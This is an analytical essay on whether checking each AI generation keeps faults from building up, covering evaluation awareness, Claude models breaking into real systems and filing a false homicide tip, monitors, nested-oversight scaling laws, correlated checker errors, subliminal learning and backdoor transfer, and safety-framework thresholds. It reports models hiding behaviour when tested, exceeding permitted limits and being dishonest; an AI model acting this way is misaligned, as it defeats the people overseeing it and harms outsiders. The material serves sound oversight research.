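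Checking each generation works only if behaviour changes as gradually as ability. An AI might have aims that differ from its makers' and act on them only when it is at least 90 per cent sure of succeeding. If its chance of success rose over five generations from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, its ability would grow in even steps, but its behaviour would stay the same for four generations and change completely in the fifth. If each of the first four passed 10,000 trials, reviewers would have 40,000 clean results, none of which would apply to the fifth model.

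Bostrom called this kind of change a treacherous turn. Dewey made an exception for it when he predicted a good chance that weaker systems would reveal some of the problems early. He also conceded that the early warnings might be too rare, come too late or have no obvious connection with the later danger. Events in 2026 support his modest prediction, since people have now seen several kinds of failure in models that are not yet catastrophic. But reckless shortcuts by one model give people little warning about a model that waits before it misbehaves.

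### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in use than in a test because it can detect when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. This difference can arise even if the model does not change between the test and its release.

Models were already good at recognising tests in 2025. The Decoder describes a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception. In tasks where models act on their own, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling tests from real work, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close behind. All three are far weaker than today's models.

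According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being tested, and that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally making it more compliant with safety expectations. Anthropic did not think this effect was hiding important problems. It said it had improved its tests, and that it also examined the model's internal workings and monitored its behaviour in pilot deployments.

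The company was less confident about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes from its system card, the document that describes a new model and its test results. One set of tests used three scenarios that gave the model chances to do serious harm, such as attempting a murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often remarked in all three that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model also knew this when it did not say so. The company chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations.

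The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on tests in which earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had changed its training by then, and the improvement lasted through later releases, so the scores may well reflect better behaviour. But a model that knows it is being tested could earn the same score without being any safer. Anthropic has since studied other ways models act against a user's instructions, such as altering records and mislabelling transcripts, which good results on the original blackmail tests did not rule out.

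Evaluation awareness can greatly reduce the value of a clean record. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 500 of 10,000 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit on failures rises from 300 a day to 6,000. Reviewers can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so they don't know the true percentage.

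*Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of tests on three Claude models, describes alignment testing as still at an early stage. An alignment test has to show what a model will do, not only what it can do. A model might pass by guessing that it is being tested, a guess that wouldn't help it pass a hard coding test.

### Tests that reached the real world

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Before releasing new models, Anthropic runs exercises that measure their hacking skills. In some of these, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Claude models then broke into real organisations' systems.

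In July 2026, Anthropic explained that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now blamed their recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. Its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality.

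After these discoveries, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Those four involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. This low rate is less reassuring when compared with the result of a British test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, with the usual safeguards switched off. The model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), affecting real people and organisations.

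The rates differ so much because very few of the 481 million transcripts put a model in a comparable situation. Only about two per cent showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. At AISI's rate, 13 runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A company can learn more from 13 trials in the right situation than from millions in unsuitable ones, but someone has to think of that situation first.

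Bad results don't necessarily predict how a model will behave outside the test either. The models in these exercises had been told to attack something and lacked safeguards that released models have. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the worst incident and tried it on several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Human checks are supposed to work this way, with people finding a failure, turning it into a test and getting a better result from the next generation, but 30 per cent is still a lot. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in the real world. It calls designing alignment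 tests that represent real use an open research problem.

### The disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude models had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data without the required token or fee, and bypassed the limits of a browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents.

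The case that drew most attention involved Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released the year before. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how the company had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it came to a police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page did not describe anyone. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy things, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but not to fill in forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

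Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had known nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not passed on to investigators.

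These cases count both for and against the checking reply. The checks before release missed the behaviour, including in a model with perfect scores on tests for more dramatic misconduct. But Anthropic's later review found it before it had caused serious harm, and the company informed the agencies and changed its practices. The review was not the only reason so little harm resulted. The false tip did no damage because it ended up as spam, more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

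None of this contradicts the finding in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models in use in the summer of 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. That finding was about catastrophes, and the October cases were far from catastrophic. It also covered only those models, so people have to assess the risk again for each generation.

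The delay would matter more if progress sped up. If a new generation came every three months, reviewers who took 72 days to find a fault would find it shortly before the next model arrived, but if one came every six weeks, the next model would already be in use. One of the four hacking incidents, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for even longer. It happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after building Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

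Anthropic's own search had missed that incident. The company found it while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Looking inside the model

People who understood why a model behaves well would depend less on how closely its tests resemble real use. Yudkowsky made this point in 2013 with the example of a program that has correctly recognised its last thousand cats. If its makers can't look inside and see how it does this, it can fail in ways they don't expect. Understanding how it works could let them predict which pictures would fool it.

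Researchers can now read a little of what happens inside a model. The Jerusalem Post describes one of Anthropic's methods, natural language autoencoders, which turn the numbers inside a model into readable text. A method like this might reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even if the model never says so. Reviewers would then know which passed tests to discount.

So far the evidence from such methods is modest. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's hacking incident, it found weak evidence in the model's internals that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The investigators also knew which moments to examine because the incident had already happened. Reviewers checking a new model before release would have to search for a problem that nobody had described, and would need separate evidence that the readable text was accurate.

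### Releasing in stages

A company can also make tests resemble use through a staged release, in which it gives a model to a few users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model in April 2026. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

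By the rule of three, after n uses without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. They should therefore expect at most about 30 failures in the next stage if it has ten times as many uses, and at most six if it has twice as many, whatever the value of n. Cautious expansion limits the number of failures before people notice a problem, but not how bad each one is, so it suits false tips better than irreversible failures.

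The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the early ones and that people notice the failures. Selected partners may use a model for different work than the public would, and 72 days is long enough for several stages to pass. A model waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would have reason to behave well while few people were using it.

Releasing a model to customers in stages does not protect against problems during its earlier use inside the company. To get the same protection internally, the company would have to introduce models to its own research in stages, starting with small tasks and few permissions. This would lose some of the speed that makes the model valuable.

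### Monitoring after release

Monitoring lets people keep checking a model in use, so they don't have to predict its behaviour from a single round of tests. It can also reveal behaviour too rare for most tests to catch. hugobowne's digest of the Mythos Preview system card, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002 per cent. At a million responses a day, that would be fewer than 100 cases of circumvention and fewer than two of clear dishonesty. Mythos Preview later appeared in the October disclosure for running commands on a university's server.

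A monitor that finds a problem afterwards helps people correct the next model, but only one that acts immediately can prevent the harm. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a system that acts immediately. When it detects an attempt to break out of a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on the main hacking incidents, the new blocking monitors caught them reliably. Another set, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident, which involved Mythos 5. Anthropic also has tools that blocked every case in the October disclosure in tests. These results are encouraging, but the developers already knew about the cases. A monitor that passes such a test may still miss a new kind of failure, just as a model that passes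 its tests may still fail in use.

Monitors therefore need their own tests against someone who is trying to get past them. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, three days after publication to clarify that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system in this way, not the whole system.

Monitoring also has to make up for tests that resemble real use less than they did before these incidents. As a precaution, Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and AISI no longer allows live access by default in its hacking tests. These restrictions protect outsiders from models under test, but many customers will use those models with internet access.

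## Whether small errors build up along a chain of checked models

Even the best tests and monitors miss some faults. If a company uses each model it approves to help check the next, a fault that people miss in one model may affect what they find in later ones. The simple chain with a constant one per cent risk at each step assumes instead that failures are independent and that nobody ever repairs a missed fault, so a real chain could do much worse or much better.

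### When smaller steps help

In nested oversight, people use a weak model they trust to oversee a stronger one, and once they have approved that model, they use it to oversee one that is stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out how the chance of success depends on the gap between the two models at each step.

They treat a check as a contest in which the stronger model tries to get past its overseer. Each side has a rating, as chess players do. If the overseer's rating is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

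p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has an even chance of winning if its rating equals its opponent's, and a 10 in 11 chance if its rating is 400 points higher. Every overseer in the chain has to win, so the chance that all n steps succeed is the product of the n probabilities.

A model's rating in this contest differs from its general ability, because a clever model may still be a poor auditor. Engels and colleagues assume that the contest rating stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. The slope is the number of contest points gained per point of general ability, and it can differ between overseeing and being overseen.

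Suppose both slopes are 1, and a company wants to go from a trusted model to one 400 points more able, either in one leap or in several equal steps. The table gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds in two cases. In the first, the overseer and the model it checks are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. In the second, the overseer is 400 points ahead when their general ability is equal, perhaps because it can inspect everything the other model does.

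| Number of steps | Points per step | Evenly matched at equal ability | Overseer 400 points ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add more contests. If the two sides are evenly matched, the overseer has slightly less than a 50% chance of winning even when the step is tiny, so dividing the leap only adds contests it is likely to lose. An overseer with an advantage gains from smaller steps at first, but beyond two steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain.

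Engels and colleagues also prove that, with these slopes, the best number of steps approaches a fixed limit of one step for every 174 points of ability as the overseer's edge grows. This is a problem for the checking reply, which treats small steps as good in themselves. The loss from extra steps is negligible only if the overseer's edge is very large. For a chain of ten 40-point steps to succeed 99 per cent of the time, the overseer would need an edge of about 1,240 points, or odds of about a thousand to one in its favour in each contest.

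To measure the edge in practice, Engels and colleagues had existing language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two opposing debaters. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated company. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight succeeds 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia, 51.7 per cent in Debate, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates fall further for larger gaps.

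The slopes are more encouraging, because in every game except Backdoor Code, models gained more from extra ability as overseers than as opponents. If a company could choose checks with this property, its overseers' position would improve as its models became more capable.

These percentages are not forecasts. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and multiplied the results instead of running a chain of oversight, and real steps may depend on one another. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the games were much simpler than a company's work. The researchers also consider their measure of general ability imperfect. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

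The formula also supposes that every model in the chain is trying to get past its overseer. If only a share h of new models would try, the risk at each step is

h × (1 − p).

If one new model in fifty tries and the overseer stops half of those that do, the risk is one per cent, as in the simple chain. A company can therefore reduce the risk both by training models that are less likely to try and by improving its checks.

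### The half-life of control

Engels and colleagues express a constant risk as a half-life, the number of generations after which the chance that people still have control has fallen to a half. If the risk of losing control for good is ε in each generation, the half-life is

ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − ε).

A 10 per cent risk per generation gives control a half-life of about 6.6 generations, or around 20 months if a new generation arrives every three months. A one per cent risk gives about 69 generations. For small risks the half-life is roughly 0.69 ÷ ε, where ε is the risk per generation, so cutting the risk to a tenth makes control last about ten times as long.

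Engels and colleagues compare this with nuclear safety, where American regulators want the risk of damage to a reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year. The same risk per generation of AI would give a half-life of about 6,900 generations. But by the rule of three, showing that the risk was this low would take 30,000 generations without a loss of control, so any such claim would have to be based on an understanding of the models and the checks.

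The half-life can also be too pessimistic, because the risk may differ between lines of models. Suppose nine companies in ten have sound methods and run no risk of failure, while the tenth has a serious blind spot and runs a 10 per cent risk in each generation. Someone who didn't know which company was which would put the risk of the first step at 1 per cent. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of success after a hundred generations would be 37 per cent. In this example it is 90 per cent, because all the failures happen at one company.

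That is little help to the company with the blind spot. It cannot tell from its record whether it has one, because a fault that nobody notices leaves the same record as no fault.

### Checkers that miss the same things

How much a second checker helps with a blind spot depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 0.5 per cent. If the first checker also makes every mistake that the second makes, both accept 5 per cent, which is no better than using the second checker alone.

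Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 per cent of false claims get past both checkers in the example, five times as many as if the checkers were independent.

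Correlations among AI models are often higher than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

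The problem seems to grow as models become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. When a company uses its latest model to check the next, both models come from the same developer, and each new pair is more accurate than the last.

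More accurate models may make fewer shared mistakes even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both models will accept the same 3.7 per cent of false claims. If their successors have error rates of 2 per cent and a correlation of 0.6, that share falls to 1.2 per cent. But the second check also catches a smaller share of the first model's mistakes, 39 per cent for the newer pair compared with 63 per cent for the older one.

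Choosing a checker from another model family does little to stop two models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models and read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but mixed pairs still accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims together, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a company would do better to measure how often two particular checkers fail together than to rely on them having different makers.

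Measuring shared errors directly requires claims whose truth is already known. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a method that partly avoids this requirement. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the number of shared errors. But the method misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Models trained to answer consistently rarely contradict themselves, so for them the guaranteed minimum is close to zero, however many errors they share.

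### How a trait passes from one model to the next

A fault can also pass directly from an older model to a newer one that it helps to train. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues found this can happen even through data that seem unrelated to the fault. They made a model prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything that did not fit the required format. A second model trained on the numbers then also preferred owls. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

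Reviewers who read such training data would find only numbers. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher. In their experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

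*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that newly learned skills and backdoors can also be passed on in this way, not only harmless preferences. A backdoor makes a model change its behaviour when it meets a particular trigger. It would be especially hard to find at a human checkpoint, since reviewers would see nothing unusual unless a test happened to contain the trigger.

An older model can influence its successor without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored the lists, and each small model was trained only on its own lists and their scores. In 17 of 46 versions of the experiment, the small model's preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, but judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive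 answers also affected what the trained models wrote. This matters for nested oversight, where an approved model may score its successor's work during training, because reviewers could read everything the successor wrote and still not see what it was learning from the scores.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models. Outside judges may therefore be more useful for keeping hidden traits out of a successor than for catching mistakes that many models share. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that a trait can pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, so the extent of this protection is in dispute.

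Researchers also disagree about whether the effect matters for large-scale training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that the effect does not require low-rank training. None of these experiments shows how strongly traits pass between the models that AI companies sell.

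### Whether inherited faults fade or grow

What happens over many generations depends on how much of a fault each model passes on. Let d be the size of the fault in one model, k the fraction of it that the next model inherits, and e the new error that each generation adds. The next model's fault is then

kd + e.

Suppose each generation multiplies the fault it inherits by k and adds a new error e. If k is below 1, the fault levels off at e ÷ (1 − k), so with k at 0.8 it never exceeds 5e. If k is exactly 1, the fault reaches 100e after a hundred generations. If k is 1.1, it reaches about 164e after thirty.

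Vo and colleagues measured something close to k. They trained a small model to love owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it generated, and repeated the process for ten generations in three separate lines. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. After the second generation, each one mentioned owls on average about a tenth less often than the one before.

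Fading this slowly would not be good enough for a dangerous trait, and tests of behaviour alone could miss what remained of it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the models had seen during training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still leaned in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. They then took the internal difference between a tenth-generation model and the original and added it to an untouched copy, which began to mention owls. Reviewers who tested the tenth generation only without the instruction would have concluded that the trait was gone.

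The study covers one harmless trait in one small model, and the researchers chose two of the three lines because the first model in each produced plenty of usable data. But *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) covers seven traits, including flattery and contempt for humanity, and reports a similar pattern. When each model trained on ordinary examples written by its predecessor, traits mostly faded or held steady. In experiments with longer documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also tended to spoil the model's writing. One model with a superstitious belief in luck ended up producing almost nothing but emojis, which any reviewer would notice.

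The exception was a method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Roe and colleagues let each model keep the weights it inherited, and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, with less damage to the writing. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how long a company keeps training the same weights, though the company could then lose some of the improvement it wants.

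Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, saw a much more worrying kind of growth, also in models that kept their weights from round to round. In their method, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra comment, such as "Excellent", and the student, which doesn't see the comment, learns to answer as the teacher would. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

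They trained two models in this way on 20 harmful requests, all of which the models had at first refused or answered safely. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, one model's compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent and the other's from 31 to 97 per cent. The models' performance on mathematics did not suffer. In another version, a simulated user praised one model's refusals, and its compliance still rose to as much as 64 per cent. The effect was worse in larger models.

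These figures come from the training stage with the highest misbehaviour scores. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harmless ones that did. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a safe model must stay safe when it learns from its own safe answers.

A standard safety test would reveal a change this large if reviewers compared the model with the right predecessor. If they accept any new model whose compliance rate is no more than two percentage points above the last one's, the rate could climb from 31 to 97 per cent in 33 rounds without any model failing. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding self-improving systems, therefore measures each model's drift from the first model instead of from the one before it. A company would still need to decide which changes to allow, since a successor is meant to differ from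 the first model in many ways.

Faults can also survive outside a model's weights. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that revises its own instructions. Misleading test tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tests without the misleading tasks.

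### Whether roughly right systems correct themselves

Later checks can find faults that earlier ones missed. Suppose a sound line of models picks up an unnoticed fault with probability ε in each generation, and that a later check finds and repairs an existing fault with probability r. In the long run, the share of the time that the line is faulty settles at

ε ÷ (ε + r).

With ε at 1 per cent and r at 50 per cent, about 2 per cent of generations are faulty, however long the chain becomes. Some of those faults might do permanent damage before anyone repairs them. If that happened in one faulty generation in ten, the probability of keeping control would take more than 300 generations to halve, compared with 69 if every missed fault ended control. These figures hold only if later checkers do not share the blind spot that let the fault through.

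In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano explains his intuition that corrigibility grows stronger from one generation to the next, which implies that the models themselves would help repair errors. An agent normally wants successors that share its own preferences, so if it has picked up a distorted version of what people want, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent wants successors that share people's preferences, even if its own picture of them is wrong. It needs only a rough idea of what people want to realise that they would like that picture to become more accurate.

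He thought a line of corrigible successors would be like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the middle. He compared the usual view of successors to walking along a balance beam, where any slip leads to a fall. For corrigible systems, k in the formula for inherited faults would be below 1, so most errors would shrink before they could add up. This would answer Yudkowsky's worry that each self-modification brings a fresh risk of error. Reviewers could then concentrate on separate, larger failures that might take a model too far off course to recover, instead of tracking every slight change in its aims.

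Christiano did not think this worked for every cooperative AI. An AI that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term aims could become their adversary if its version of those aims differed slightly from theirs. He also granted that some small changes to a mind would take it straight out of the ravine. And a model that has learned to be corrigible might stop being so in unfamiliar conditions, and its corrigibility could not protect it from that failure.

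Christiano attributed an encyclopedia entry on the subject to Yudkowsky, who feared that an AI might seem corrigible while weak and then behave in extreme ways once intelligent enough to reconsider the principle behind its corrigibility. Christiano doubted this because he expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, instead of being one principle among others for it to think about. The experiments with owls and luck don't settle the matter. They show traits persisting or fading through training, but none of the models could decide what its successor should be like.

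A later critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that people and a cooperative AI would quickly repair the faults they could see, but expects the repairs to stop before they reach the most serious ones. It compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak that appears there, but to prepare for the storm they have to work out what will be different at sea and design for it.

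Shipbuilders can do this because they understand waves and steel. AI developers understand much less about how training affects behaviour in new conditions. If they respond to a bad action by training the model not to repeat it, they may remove the sign of a fault and leave its cause in place. They can't rely on the AI to supply this understanding, because it too has to guess how it will change after years of research and redesign. According to the critique, every fault people repair improves their chances somewhat, but this path is still almost certain to fail.

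That verdict rests largely on its author's attempts to imagine undetectable faults in different designs, and the critique acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the danger. The argument about repair is stronger and changes the calculation. Suppose that nine in ten new faults are visible enough for each later check to have a 50 per cent chance of repairing them, but that nobody can detect the rest. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault, the chance that the line has a visible fault soon levels off at just under 2 per cent. The chance that it has a hidden one keeps rising by about a tenth of a percentage point per generation, overtaking the chance of a visible fault after about 18 generations and reaching nearly 10 per cent after a hundred. Reviewers would still find and repair faults at a steady rate, so their record would not show this increase.

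## Whether a failed check stops the next generation

Reviewers can keep faults from building up only if somebody acts on what they find. A company that examines every model and then uses them all hasn't kept any bad ones out of the chain. For human checks to substitute for a theory of successor trust, reviewers need the power to block a model, just as a building inspector can withhold a permit.

Suppose reviewers recognise 90 per cent of unsafe models, and the company holds back half of the models that fail. It then stops 45 per cent of the unsafe ones. If better tests let reviewers recognise 99 per cent, the company would still stop only 49.5 per cent. If it instead held back every model that failed, it would stop 90 per cent with the existing tests.

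### What makes a check binding

A check is binding if people set the criterion beforehand, someone has the authority and time to apply it, and nobody uses the model until it passes.

A company that sets its criterion after seeing the results can usually find one that the model meets. This needn't be dishonest, because safety results are often ambiguous and a lot of money depends on reading them favourably. A reviewer whose manager can overrule the verdict can advise against the next generation but can't stop it. Hurried checks also find less. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy history that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. If a model writes code for its successor while reviewers are still examining it, rejecting the model afterwards doesn't remove its influence on the successor.

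Some arrangements let outsiders examine models closely but not block them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with access like that of employees. They are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Their stated duties do not include deciding whether the company may use a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

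### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities call for extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its threshold for automated research depends partly on the pace of progress, which Anthropic counts as doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If capability, measured by effective compute, used to grow ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would require it to grow about 81-fold.

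OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 based its highest threshold for self-improvement on how long it takes to advance one model generation, such as from o1 to o3. AI would meet the threshold if it cut that time to a fifth of what it was in 2024, or about four weeks, for several months running.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that meets the threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | An AI agent is better at research than human scientists |
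| Pace that meets it | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further | A generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
| What follows | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

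OpenAI's framework sets a stricter consequence, but its test of pace could come too late. At four weeks per generation, three months of sustained acceleration would produce three new generations before anyone could confirm that AI had met the threshold. OpenAI could act earlier if it recognised the superhuman research agent. The framework also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards and certain other conditions were met.

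Anthropic has acted on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

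A July revision narrowed the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the trend might continue without speeding up. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it is less suitable for deciding when people need stronger checks, since AI would already be responsible for half the progress.

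Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company must get an outside review if it withholds important information from the public version of its risk report. But the reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. Their comments can embarrass the company, but they have no power to block a model. If the case for going ahead rests largely on risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must also approve the report.

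### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a binding check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still ruled out training or deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

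Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. It argues in its current policy that if one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the cautious company will lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. An executive gave TIME a similar reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

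The image comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. A criterion fixed beforehand is useful in the same way, because it still applies when the company would rather ignore it. But two weeks before the change, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its old threshold for AI research, it admitted that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like.

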